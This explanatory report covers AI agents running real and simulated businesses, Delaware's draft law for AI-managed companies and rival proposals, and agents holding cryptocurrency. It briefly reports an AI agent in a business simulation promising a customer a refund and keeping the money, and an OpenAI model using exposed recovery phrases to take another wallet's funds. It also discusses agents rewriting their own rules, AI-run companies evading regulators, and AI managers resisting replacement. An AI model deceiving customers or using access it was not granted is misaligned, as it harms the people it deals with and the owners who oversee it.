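| Money | Spent it with the company card | Andon Labs supplied the $100,000 and the card |
| Stock | Chose, priced and ordered it | Staff handle the goods |
| Hiring | Advertised, interviewed and selected | Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees pay |
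| Dismissal | Recommended it | Andon Labs prompted, reviewed and carried it out |
| Sales | Takes orders by telephone and starts the payment | A clerk directs customers to the telephone |

Andon Labs gave Luna all of its power and can take it back by cancelling the card or shutting down the agent. The company would still owe rent and wages, as it does while Luna runs the shop. Carson could sell the drinks himself, which the SFGATE reporter thought would be faster. The main loss would be the research and the publicity. If a supplier went unpaid or a worker sued, the claim would be against Andon Labs, which has assets and signed the contracts. In explaining why pay is guaranteed, the company said that "for now" no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone.

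It is less settled what still needs a person. Luna can buy stock without approval, which Claudius couldn't do, so Andon Labs has given up some control in that respect in about a year. In September it went further and announced Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business over to agents with access to email, telephones and banking. Pion is a research preview with a waiting list. Owners who use it for ordinary businesses may not share Andon Labs' interest in watching every decision.

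### Simulated businesses

Testing a model in a real shop is slow and expensive, so researchers also use simulated shops. Andon Labs' Vending-Bench gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine, with simulated customers and suppliers. In a later version, the agent runs the business for a simulated year, and its score is its final bank balance. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average. This was a large profit, but far below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs thought a good strategy could earn. Some of the model's methods were dishonest. In one run, for example, it promised a customer a refund and then kept the money.

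In late 2025, Skyfall AI, another San Francisco startup, published Mini Amusement Parks, a simulator in which the player runs a theme park, as in the computer game *RollerCoaster Tycoon*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* that human players did several times better than the leading language-model agents.

Simulations are better than a single shop for comparing models because they can run the same year many times. But they leave out most of what went wrong on Union Street. For example, a formula generates the simulated customers, whereas real ones have walked past Andon Market for months. A high score is also evidence only of capability, since the agent doesn't earn real money.

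### Skyfall's AI chief executive

In July 2026 Skyfall announced that it would buy a real software or online retail business, a small one costing up to $1 million, put an AI in charge and double the revenue within six months. The AI would control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, and people would keep only the legal duties, such as signing the purchase documents, setting up the bank account and filing taxes, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026).

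Skyfall AI went ahead with the plan on a larger scale than it had announced. By 9 November it had bought three small digital businesses and was running them with a network of agents called Steve. Monthly revenue had risen by 127.7% at one business. At another it was still 3% below its level at the time of purchase, though Skyfall says that business has stabilised after five years of decline. Steve had been running the third for only a week. All the figures come from the company, which is keeping the names of the businesses secret. Even if they are accurate, they don't show how much Steve contributed beyond what a new owner with money and attention would have achieved, and the six months aren't over.

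In a press release, Skyfall calls Steve the world's first AI chief executive and invites startups to run "100% autonomously" on it, but also says that a human owner sets the direction and makes the business-critical decisions. Before Steve acts, a program checks the proposed action against a set of rules. It then allows the action, allows it and notifies the owner, requests approval, or blocks it. For example, an owner might let Steve refund up to $30 automatically and require approval for anything larger. That limit would give Steve less discretion than many shop assistants have, but an owner can set it much higher.

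Steve can also change its own code and working methods. During one website update, two of its agents kept passing the same task back and forth, because neither took responsibility and one lacked the access to finish it. Steve then changed its procedures so that a coordinating agent settles such disputes. Skyfall says that such changes must stay within the owner's rules, but the checking program also applies some rules "learnt over time". If the owner does not read and approve those learnt rules, the system is setting some of the limits on its own authority.

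### Why profit would not make the agent independent

If Andon Market became profitable, the money would belong to Andon Labs, which could still cancel Luna's card. A fund manager who earns millions for a bank is in a similar position at work, but has savings and can take another job. Luna has neither option. For profit to give it much independence, Luna would need funds that its owner couldn't reach or a legal form that let it own the business.

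Profit would protect Luna indirectly, by giving the founders a reason to keep it running. They would be glad to close a shop that loses $8,000 a month. If the shop earned that much, closing it would mean giving up income, though not much if a human manager could earn most of it. Dependence protects an AI more than profit does. The hospitals' purchasing agent may never earn a dollar, but it would be much harder to switch off than an AI running a successful gift shop, because the hospitals depend on it.

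The subsidy also limits what we can learn from the losses. An ordinary owner would probably have closed Andon Market or changed its stock by now, but Andon Labs gets research and newspaper coverage from the shop's failures. Luna therefore hasn't had to make enough money to keep the shop open, and the fact that it is still open is no evidence that Luna could.

The trials show that an AI agent can take part in a real economy with fairly little help. Wholesalers shipped the goods it ordered, and people accepted jobs after it interviewed them, which is evidence that businesses and workers will deal with software. But each of them was in effect dealing with a solvent company that paid the bills and guaranteed the wages. If a landlord let a shop based on Luna's takings alone, with no company to sue for the rent, that would be much better evidence that an AI system had economic standing of its own.

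## Companies managed by an AI: Delaware's draft bill and its rivals

Luna can't legally own Andon Market, but a company can, although it isn't human either. When somebody registers a company, the state recognises a new legal person with its own name, property and debts. The company can't sign anything itself, so the law counts certain people's acts as the company's. If an authorised manager signs a lease, the company becomes the tenant, and the landlord sues the company for any unpaid rent. The company's owners can normally lose only the money they put in, a protection called limited liability.

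An AI system could therefore use property and make contracts through a company without being a legal person, as long as the company's acts followed the system's decisions. American law already allows part of this. Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, points out in *From Slaves to Synths?* that contracts are valid even when programs make them under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that almost every state has adopted. The parties to such a contract are still the people or companies that use the programs. It is less clear whether a company needs a human in charge.

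### Bayern's company without owners

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that existing statutes already let software direct a company. The directors of a Delaware corporation must be human, as *How to Count AIs* notes, so Bayern relies on a more flexible form, the limited liability company or LLC. The owners of an LLC, known as members, can write almost any rules they like into its operating agreement. Bayern's route has three steps:

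1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC must do whatever a certain program decides.
3. The person withdraws, leaving the LLC with no members.

If the law accepts the third step, the company still exists and owns its property, and nobody has the right to overrule the program. The program would then have something close to independent control, although a court could still dissolve the company and a hosting firm could switch off the server.

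The third step is the weakest, because state laws generally dissolve an LLC that has no members, often after 90 days. Bayern argued that some statutes let the operating agreement override this rule. He also suggested having two LLCs own each other, so that each always has a member. A judge might well refuse to enforce an arrangement whose only purpose is to leave nobody in charge.

According to GovTech, Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told the state's AI commission that an AI agent probably couldn't start an LLC because the state's rules involve "human touches". This only partly answers Bayern, because in his scheme a human starts the company and the program takes over later.

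### What Delaware's draft would allow

Delaware's view matters because nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered there, including more than two thirds of the Fortune 500 (Quinn, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, 2026). In June 2026, a state committee proposed a new kind of business for AI agents. The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) calls it an artificial intelligence company, or AIC.

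As the AIC's manager, an AI agent runs the business, makes contracts for the company and must keep a signed record of everything it does. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes the plan as giving an AI agent its own legal entity, but the entity would belong to its sole member, which can be a human or a Delaware company, partnership or trust. The member has the right to the profits, can replace the agent and can dissolve the company at will.

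The draft also limits the agent's powers. Only the member may start a lawsuit in the company's name, although Spotlight Delaware, a local news organisation, reported that John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who was the draft's main author, said AI agents could do almost anything in business, even file lawsuits. If the company loses its AI manager, the member must run the business and appoint a new agent within 30 days.

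The draft blocks both of Bayern's arrangements. An AIC without a member dissolves, and one AIC can't be the member of another. But the text doesn't expressly stop an AIC from owning an ordinary LLC that then becomes the member of another AIC. During the trial, officials could refuse an application to create such a chain, but they might not notice one if the law became permanent and registration became routine.

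An AIC may pursue any lawful purpose except banking, but it must have enough money. It has to be able to continue in business, pay its debts on time and hold sufficient capital for the kind of work it does. It must also meet two numerical conditions:

*A* > *L* + *M* and *C* ≥ *M*

Here *A* is the company's total assets, *L* its total liabilities, including ones that may never fall due, and *C* its cash and assets it can quickly turn into cash. *M* is a minimum amount that the secretary of state would set. The draft gives no figure for *M*, so nobody can yet tell how much the test would protect creditors.

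Many legal claims depend on knowledge or intent, which are hard to prove when a machine acted. Under another clause, the law would presume that the agent and the company know any fact the agent holds or can derive from its training, and that the agent intended its acts and any consequences an ordinary careful person would have foreseen. Courts could apply these presumptions without settling whether software really has intentions. If an agent sold a customer's data after reading a contract that forbade it, the customer's lawyers wouldn't have to find the moment in its logs when it decided to break the contract.

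### The supervised trial

At first, AICs could exist only in a "regulatory sandbox", a trial in which the state relaxes some rules under supervision. The sandbox would last 30 months, and each company would have to finish its test within 24 months. A committee of ten voting members, including the attorney general and the chief justice, would decide who could take part. The secretary of state would chair it. Applicants could ask for exemptions from particular state rules, but the agency responsible for a rule could refuse. Criminal and consumer protection laws would still apply in full.

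The trial would be more limited than the permanent law in two ways. Only an organisation can apply, so a person who wanted to own an AIC would first have to form a company. And an AIC could only offer what it was testing to other organisations, because the draft's definition of a customer excludes individuals. A shop like Andon Market therefore couldn't sell to individual shoppers.

Each applicant must swear that it has the technical and operational ability to terminate its AI agent. It must also describe its emergency measures for stopping unauthorised activity and its plan for meeting obligations to customers afterwards. Most businesses prepare less for revocation before using an agent. But the draft doesn't require anyone to test the shutdown mechanism, and a sworn statement is weak evidence that the mechanism would work on an agent that had obtained access elsewhere.

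The secretary of state, or someone the secretary chose, could immediately suspend a company's participation and order it to dissolve if there were reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. The company could appeal to the committee, but no further. An AI manager would therefore have only delegated authority, which either the member or the state could withdraw. Ending a test would probably cause little disruption, since customers would know its end date from the start.

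### The bill's prospects and the congressional inquiry

Quinn reported that the proposal was still a draft on 19 November 2026 and that nobody had introduced it in the General Assembly. Supporters expect it to be introduced in 2027. To pass, it would need a three-fifths majority in each chamber, because it creates a $1,000 annual tax on every AIC.

On 26 October James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, about the draft bill, asking for documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement. Comer warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

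The question about industry involvement is fair. Patibanda-Sanchez, who would chair the committee and could run the trial, promoted the plan in *Fortune* with John Nay, the founder of Norm Ai, which leads the public-private partnership developing the plan. Delaware also has a financial interest. Company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI commission that a successful new type of company would be a "huge benefit". These interests are a reason to want the results made public, though they don't make the plan a bad one. Under the draft, many of the records companies submit would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law.

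### An example: who pays when the company can't

Boxwood AIC, an invented company, buys cardboard boxes from factories and sells them to other businesses. Its member is Boxwood Holdings, an LLC with several human investors. The AIC has $120,000 in cash and no other assets, it owes suppliers $20,000, and its minimum capital is $50,000. It passes both numerical conditions, because its total assets of $120,000 exceed the $70,000 of debts and minimum capital combined, and its cash exceeds the $50,000 minimum.

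The AI manager then promises a cosmetics firm gift boxes for Christmas, orders the wrong size and misses the season. A court awards the firm $300,000. Boxwood AIC now owes $320,000 and has $120,000. If its creditors share the money in proportion to their claims, each receives 37.5 cents per dollar owed, so the cosmetics firm gets $112,500 and remains $187,500 short.

Under the draft's basic rule, the debt belongs to the AIC alone, and Boxwood Holdings isn't liable merely for being the member. The firm also can't argue that the AIC was merely Boxwood's agent or instrument, as long as the AIC had adequate capital when the manager made its mistake.

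However, another clause requires the member to add money whenever necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalised, and creditors can enforce this duty. After the judgment, Boxwood AIC would need assets of more than $370,000 to pass the test again, so Boxwood Holdings would have to contribute just over $250,000. That would be enough to pay everyone in full. Read literally, this clause removes most of the protection the basic rule provides.

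A court would have to reconcile the two clauses. It might decide that the duty applies only while the company is trading normally, or it might make Boxwood Holdings pay. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that the law professor Ann Lipton questions whether an AIC would give its owners the intended protection. The conflict between the clauses is one good reason to doubt it. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, worries instead that the shield looks too generous and lacks a developed justification. Both could be right, since a badly drafted shield might protect some owners too much and others hardly at all.

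In some circumstances the member's position is clearly worse:

| Circumstance | Consequence for Boxwood Holdings |
|---|---|
| The AIC had too little capital when it broke the contract | The firm can argue that the AIC was the member's agent or instrument |
| The member used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law | The member is liable, however much capital the AIC had |
| The member let the AIC trade when it knew, or should have known, that the activity was outside the AIC's stated purpose | The member is liable, however much capital the AIC had |
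| The member took a payment from the AIC knowing that it would leave too little capital | The member must return the excess |

The draft's definition of "wilful" includes violations that the member should have recognised as illegal, even if it did not. A member that never checked on its agent might therefore be liable for the agent's violations, if a court found that the member had used the company to commit them.

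Even if Boxwood Holdings is liable, the human investors behind it usually aren't, because it is a limited liability company too. The trial's rule that only organisations can apply therefore gives the people who profit a second layer of protection from liability. Applicants must prove that they have adequate capital themselves, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The AI manager pays nothing in any of these cases because it has no assets.

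### Does a legal form make AI agents answerable?

In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (*Fortune*, 2026), Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez support the bill, arguing that AI agents will do business whether or not the law provides for them. They say a legal form gives people an entity to sue and makes the agent's conduct traceable. Without one, they argue, the activity will move offshore or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. Nay wrote in *Science* in 2023 that the laws of several states don't clearly rule out a company run by an AI agent alone.

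This is a good argument about anonymous software, because a registered name, a known member, a log and a pool of capital would help anyone it harmed. The argument is less convincing about the companies most likely to apply, which the law can already identify. In 2024, as *Law at the Speed of AI* notes, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for the wrong information it had given a passenger. If a business like that moved an agent into an AIC, a victim might be able to collect less. Operators who want to stay anonymous have little reason to join a trial that requires a named member and audits.

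Chesterman thinks legal personality for AI systems would let people "hide behind synthetic fronts". His example is a driverless car that is a legal person. The manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which would be pointless if the car owned nothing. He accepts that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons but argues that none should at present. He would rather strengthen existing law by requiring traceable software, strict duties of oversight and financial security for possible harms.

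Delaware's draft is closer to this position than it first appears. Chesterman accepts that states could create corporate structures for AI systems if necessary, provided any limit on liability is transparent and subject to the rules that bind other companies. The AIC has an owner, a capital test and exceptions for fraud. The remaining disagreement is largely about how much money the company must hold and who pays when it isn't enough. That can't be settled until the secretary of state sets a minimum and a court interprets the duty to add capital.

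### Giving AI systems something to lose

In *How to Count AIs*, the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. They want these companies to help identify which AI did something, as well as who the owner is. An agent could, for example, split into 17 copies, consult another company's model and then delete the copies, so a victim may struggle to find either the person responsible or the system that made the decision.

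Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, and no act would legally count as the company's without it. The human owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AI systems. Anyone harmed by the company could trace its acts through the certificate to the owner.

The proposal goes further than Delaware's in expecting the law to influence the AI systems themselves. The company would own the money and computing power that its AI managers need for their goals. Paying damages would leave less for those goals, so a competent manager would take precautions even if obeying the law was not one of its goals. Managers would also have reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals. Companies whose managers chose the wrong systems would waste their resources and close, and over time the survivors would behave like single, stable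 actors that respond to fines.

The argument holds only if AI managers plan over long periods and act to protect the company's future resources. Luna forgot its own attendance policy, so the prospect of a fine next year probably would not change what it did today. More capable managers might respond better to fines, which would make them easier for courts to influence. But a manager that avoids fines because it needs the company's money has the same reason to avoid being replaced, so its owner could find it harder to control.

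Salib and Goldstein defend a broader version of the idea in an article for the *Virginia Law Review* and argue that giving AI systems some legal rights could make humans safer. They are concerned with future systems that are powerful enough to threaten people and have goals that conflict with theirs. If each side expects the other to try to disable it, attacking first may be the safer choice for both, even though both would be better off at peace. Rights to make contracts and hold property would let the two sides trade, and each would lose the benefits of that trade by attacking.

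Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side, attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 4, being attacked while peaceful is worth 0, and war is worth 1. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1. If trade raises the value of peace to 5, neither side gains by attacking a peaceful opponent. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too, getting 1 instead of 0, so the two sides also need some reason to trust each other.

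The result depends on trade being worth more than conquest. If an AI system could take everything for itself, attacking might be worth 10 to it, and a right to trade worth only 5 wouldn't stop it. Even if the rights kept the peace, they would let AI systems build up wealth that people had promised not to take back. Delaware's draft offers no such bargain, because the profits go to the member and the agent has no right to keep its job.

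### Companies that copy themselves

Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, think that companies run by AI would gain a company's rights but escape much of its accountability. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) summarises their December 2026 study of these companies, which they call machine corporations, or M-corps.

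They imagine thousands of M-corps registered in the Marshall Islands, which already recognises organisations governed by software, and doing business in the United States or Europe. When a regulator pursues one, the group files court challenges, moves its assets to sister companies and sets up new ones. *Human Indignity* (2018) describes an early version of the same problem, in which a company creates a "suicidal corporation" to carry out an illegal plan and then cease to exist.

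Criminals already hide behind shell companies, but each company needs people to run it, who cost money, make mistakes and sometimes talk to prosecutors. Software that could manage a thousand companies as cheaply as ten would remove much of that restraint, though it would still need registrars to accept the companies and banks to open their accounts. In Delaware's trial, the committee must approve every AIC, so companies couldn't be copied freely there. The scenario is therefore mainly an argument against easy registration elsewhere.

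Hoel and Aguirre's other main point is that nobody can put an M-corp in prison. Suppose breaking a rule earns a company $1 million but carries a 10% chance of a $5 million fine. The expected fine is only $500,000, so the violation pays. A human chief executive might still refuse because of the risk of prison, but an AI manager faces no such risk. If the company has already moved its money to a sister company, even the fine may go uncollected.

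Prison is a weaker deterrent for ordinary companies than this suggests, since many corporate cases end in fines and no executive goes to jail. It also works only if the person who could be jailed makes the decisions. The essay *machine organizations* points out that imprisoning someone who is an officer in name only wouldn't affect how such an organisation operates.

Hoel and Aguirre therefore want every company to have a named person who really controls it and answers for its conduct. They would also link every AI agent to a human supervisor through a national registry, ban AI reasoning that people can't read, and use anti-money-laundering rules to keep M-corps out of banks. They admit they haven't worked out how to stop people from taking money to act as the responsible human. Delaware's draft wouldn't satisfy them, because the member can be another company, and the individual who represents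 that member needn't have real control over the AI agent.

### Argentina's plan and the laws already in force

Argentina has proposed the most ambitious version of the idea. In June 2026 President Javier Milei called for "non-human corporations" run entirely by AI agents, according to Landymore's *Argentina Moves to Legalize "Non-Human Corporations" Run by AI* (2026). The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that countries granting AI systems legal personhood risk becoming "an AI state", where non-human corporations could in effect rule the people. The Irish Times' *Argentina's AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026) replies that corporations already act as non-human intelligences, pursuing profit whatever the damage to human life.

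The comparison is useful, but it leaves out how companies are restrained today. Employees can refuse orders, leak documents or resign, and shareholders can dismiss the management. A company run by AI loses most of the restraint that employees provide, and keeps the restraint from shareholders only if they pay attention. For Argentina's plan, the rules on who may own these companies and who may remove their managers will therefore matter more than the lack of a human chief executive.

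At least four American states, including Idaho, North Dakota and Utah, have moved in the opposite direction by prohibiting legal personhood for AI. Utah's ban doesn't conflict with its trials of AI prescribing, because the trials gave the AI no legal status.

These bans would do little to stop an ordinary company from letting software make all its decisions, because the company was already a legal person before anyone connected it to an AI model. Hoel and Aguirre make the same criticism. A Delaware AIC would probably escape the bans for this reason too, although opponents could point out that the draft's definition of a "person" includes an AI agent when the word refers to the manager. A state that wanted to prevent AI-run companies would have to regulate who controls a company, and then decide how to treat companies formed in other states.

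California has concentrated on liability instead. Its law AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable or whether their conduct caused it, so they aren't automatically liable.

AB 316 would give limited help to the cosmetics firm in the example, even if a California court heard the case. It would stop Boxwood AIC from blaming its AI manager, but Boxwood AIC has already lost the case and has only $120,000. Boxwood Holdings would argue that the debt belongs to a different company, and AB 316 wouldn't block that defence because it doesn't involve blaming the AI.

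## Software agents that hold money

A company can open a bank account because it is a legal person and the bank can find out who owns it. A cryptocurrency wallet requires neither legal personhood nor an identifiable owner. The coins are entries in a public ledger kept by many computers, and each entry belongs to an address. Every address has a matching secret number, the private key, and the network accepts any payment signed with that key, whether a person or a program signed it.

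Whoever has the key can therefore spend the money, whether or not they have a right to it. *OpenAI Agent Used Another Wallet's Sepolia Test Funds* (Jones, 2026) reported that an OpenAI research model found recovery phrases that people had left exposed in public. A recovery phrase is a list of words from which software can rebuild a key. The model used the phrases to access another wallet's coins. These were test coins with no market value, but real ones would have moved just as easily. An AI agent with a key has practical control of money it can't legally own.

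A wallet lets an agent hold money without a bank having to accept it as a customer. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) rejects the claim, often made by firms that sell wallets for agents, that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. It points out that agents can also use ordinary financial services through software, and that an operator can still shut down the servers an agent runs on.

### Truth Terminal

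The best-known AI with money is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the New Zealand artist and researcher Andy Ayrey released on the social network X in June 2024. He had trained an open model from Meta on his conversations with a version of Anthropic's Claude. The bot posted crude jokes and promoted a mock religion based on an old internet shock image. In July the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin as what he called a no-strings-attached grant. The bot had written to him that it needed hardware, technical support and a stipend for Ayrey, according to Solana Compass' *Truth Terminal*.

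A much larger sum followed in October, when an anonymous account launched Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), a memecoin named after the religion. Memecoins are cryptocurrencies that people buy mostly as a joke or a bet. An X user asked the bot for a wallet address so that people could send it GOAT, and it replied with one. It soon had about 1.93 million GOAT, worth $1 million once the price reached 52 cents. The price then plunged because someone took a spelling mistake as proof that a human was writing the posts (Lazar 2024, *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*). Buyers were evidently paying partly because they believed the author was an AI.

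Truth Terminal couldn't spend any of this money. Many people tried to trick it into sending them coins, which Lazar calls pointless because the bot could act only through Ayrey. Ayrey said he managed the wallet and would transfer it to a trust or something similar, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*. By December 2024, Ayrey and other members of a council had to approve any transfer of the funds.

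In January 2025 Ayrey announced a foundation to hold the wallets and the intellectual property. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) reports that he and a finance committee had just sold some of the bot's Fartcoin, another memecoin inspired by its output, to an anonymous buyer who agreed not to disrupt the market. They spent part of the proceeds on more GOAT. Ayrey eventually wants Truth Terminal to become an autonomous entity, but according to a Solana Compass profile from October 2025 or later, the project's roadmap still listed its "legal container" as in progress. It is therefore unclear who legally owns the wallets, though it is fairly clear that people control them.

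Ayrey described the foundation as a kind of guardianship or conservatorship, according to CoinGape's *GOAT Price Pumps 16% As Truth Terminal Dumps FARTCOIN For Goatseus Maximus*. The comparison is generous, because a guardian manages money that belongs to someone else, and a court can remove a guardian who misuses it. Truth Terminal owns nothing, so the main constraint on the council is the foundation's own rules.

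The bot may still have some influence over its money. Ayrey told Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, that its humour had persuaded him to act on its behalf. But he said he chooses among the model's possible continuations, so an outsider can't tell how much he is following the bot's preferences and how much he is selecting them.

### Payment systems built for agents

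Crypto firms and payment companies are competing to handle agents' money. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched wallets for AI agents on 11 February 2026, according to BlockEden.xyz's *When Machines Get Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026). In August, Fortune reported that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had launched an identity tool and wallet for AI shopping. Valentin's *The Agent Economy* divides the main payment systems by purpose: Google's AP2 for payments a person has authorized, ACP for shopping, and x402 for tiny payments between machines.

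With x402, an agent might ask a website for a weather forecast and get back a price. The agent signs a payment authorisation with its key, and a firm called a facilitator submits it to the blockchain and pays the network fee. The payment is usually in USDC, a digital token that its issuer, Circle, promises to exchange for a dollar.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of software agents that hold money, uses "digital wallet" for coins on a blockchain, balances that a company holds for the agent, and borrowed payment credentials such as a card. These three kinds of wallet differ greatly in who can stop the agent from spending and who can get the money back.

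| Where the money is | Who can stop the agent spending it | Who can reverse a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Company card | The company or the card issuer | The issuer, after a successful dispute |
| Balance that a firm holds for the agent | The firm | The firm, if the money hasn't left its system |
| USDC, with the key under the agent's control | Circle, by blocking the address | Nobody, though the recipient can send a refund |
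| Bitcoin, with the key under the agent's control | Nobody without the key | Nobody, though the recipient can send a refund |

The last column matters because agents are easy to fool. Valentin notes that a malicious web page can trick an agent into making a payment that has a valid signature but that its owner didn't intend. A card customer can dispute that payment, but a bitcoin owner would depend on the thief to return the money.

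Payment counts are a poor measure of how much trade agents conduct. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 136.7 million x402 payments on Coinbase's Base blockchain between September 2025 and June 2026, worth $44.1 million in total, an average of about 32 cents each. They also traced which wallets had funded which. In 21% of the payments, which carried 54% of the value, a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. In another 64%, the payer and the recipient belonged to the same cluster of linked wallets. Some of the payments within clusters may be a legitimate firm's internal bookkeeping, but they aren't evidence of customers. Faking activity costs almost nothing because the facilitators pay the fees, and the whole count could be reproduced for about $356,000.

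Up to $20.3 million of the total might be genuine, but the researchers could trace only $187,861 to a service they could name. Among the 624 advertised recipients that had ever been paid, median lifetime earnings were $3.96. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) found less money in a smaller sample, $639,049 across 11.64 million payments. A payment by an agent isn't necessarily income for another agent, since the seller may be an ordinary company.

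### Agents meant to live on their earnings

Some developers want agents to earn enough to cover their own running costs. Conway, which rents servers to AI agents, publishes a free template for an agent called the Automaton. According to Bankless, the Automaton regularly checks its wallet balance, spends less when the balance is low and stops running when it reaches zero. It can rent a server from Conway without a person opening an account or approving the purchase, though Conway can still refuse service.

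The company iLands runs a network of agents that look for paid work by email. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that more than a dozen of them wrote to the news site Futurism in six weeks. One, called Yun, had a profile picture resembling a child and was trying to earn its first $20. It wrote that its service had received no orders in 26 days and that each action drained its budget, making the search for work "a survival mechanic". An agent's own account of its finances is weak evidence, though the only obvious reason for Yun to exaggerate its lack of customers would be to win sympathy. The budget is internal to iLands, so the company could presumably top it up at any time.

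An agent funds itself if its average daily income covers its costs:

*R* ≥ *C* + *S* + *H*

Here *R* is income, *C* is the cost of computing, including servers and failed attempts, *S* is the cost of outside services and transaction fees, and *H* is the pay of any people the agent hires. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar condition without a term for hired people.

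Suppose an agent that translates product manuals has $3,000. It earns $40 a day and spends $55: $30 on computing, $10 on services and $15 on a human proofreader. It loses $15 a day, so its money lasts 200 days. If computing became 60% cheaper, its costs would fall to $37 a day and it would gain $3 a day. If computing stayed at the old price but income rose to $60 a day, it would gain $5 a day. In either case the agent could go on indefinitely, barring a long run of bad luck. With costs of $37 a day and no customers, the $3,000 would last 81 days.

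Few real figures exist. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or $29 a day. They also mention a model that costs roughly $1 an hour to run in some configurations, or about $24 a day. An agent with that income and that cost would have about $5 a day left for all other expenses. But one week is a short record, and Qu and colleagues found limited evidence that agents could support themselves for long in realistic conditions.

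In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) used a simulation to test whether AI agents could earn enough to keep running. Groups of six agents, running on GPT or DeepSeek models, competed to solve cybersecurity puzzles for units of "energy". Each agent started with 38 units and used 3 a day, plus a small amount for every call to the model. Agents that ran out were eliminated. In the 12 main runs, the agents earned 944 units in total, about a quarter of the roughly 3,840 that their recorded activity used. They lasted an average of 11 of the 25 days. Each day's puzzles were worth 70 units, more than enough to support a whole group, so the agents failed mostly because they solved too few puzzles.

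The researchers set those prices and chose the puzzles, so better models or easier work could reverse the result. The agents also gave each other energy. In 30 of the 34 cases where the recipient had too little for the next day's charge, it survived that charge. Such help was about as common in runs where the researchers had removed the instruction to survive. A group of agents that shares money could therefore last longer than any one agent's balance would suggest.

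### Why copies would compete away the profit

Cheaper computing helps the translation agent only until competitors use it too. Suppose customers spend $400 a day on such translation and ten copies of the agent share the work, earning $40 each. Each copy costs $37 a day to run, so they all make a small profit and somebody starts an eleventh. Each copy now earns $36.36 and loses 64 cents a day. Human businesses face the same pressure, but copying a program takes minutes rather than the years needed to train a translator. Customers can also use an AI model themselves. Tangermann notes that Futurism could use ChatGPT to generate, for free, the kind of articles the agents were offering to write.

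To keep a profit, an agent would need something its copies lacked, such as a customer's trust or exclusive data. Hadfield and Koh describe a more extreme theoretical result by Ely and Szentes, set in a very simplified economy where machines can make either goods for people or more machines. If buyers can't perfectly tell normal machines from ones that multiply too fast, the fast-multiplying ones take over and human consumption falls to zero. The translation agents would stop multiplying much sooner, because each new copy needs paying customers.

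An AI agent that is given enough money does not need to earn any. At $55 a day, $1 million would keep the translation agent running for about 50 years with no income. Truth Terminal's coins were nominally worth that much within months of its first post, although selling them all at once would have lowered the price. For now, donors and speculators look like a more plausible source of long-term funding for an AI than customers.

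### Who can get at the key

An agent has only delegated authority if somebody else can empty its wallet, however much money it holds. In the simplest arrangement, the owner has the key to the wallet or a copy of it. The translation agent's owner could then take the $3,000 at any time, and the agent would stop running when its next server bill came due.

Several people can also share control of a wallet. It can require, say, three signatures from a group of five, so that no single member can steal the money or be forced to hand it over. Truth Terminal's council shares control in a similar way, though it may rely on an agreement among its members instead of the wallet's software. Sharing control slows revocation, and if three of the five lose their keys, nobody can move the money.

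There may also be no person who can retrieve the key. This could happen by accident, if the owner dies without leaving a copy, or by design, if software creates the key inside a secure enclave, a part of a chip that even the machine's operator can't read. The agent could still sign payments, but nobody could take its money back. This case comes closest to independent control, and it leaves victims of the agent's mistakes with little recourse. A court can order a person to surrender a key, but here no person has it, and the agent lacks the legal personality that some proposals for AI-run companies would provide.

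People could still stop such an agent without recovering its money. If the hosting company switched off its server and no copy of the key existed elsewhere, the agent would stop and its coins would stay on the ledger forever. Its model provider could close its account, as OpenAI did with the chatbot that Victor Miller promised would govern Cheyenne. An exchange could refuse to convert its coins into dollars, and Circle could block its USDC. The agent could avoid some of these dependencies by running an open model and paying its host in cryptocurrency, but it would still depend on that host.

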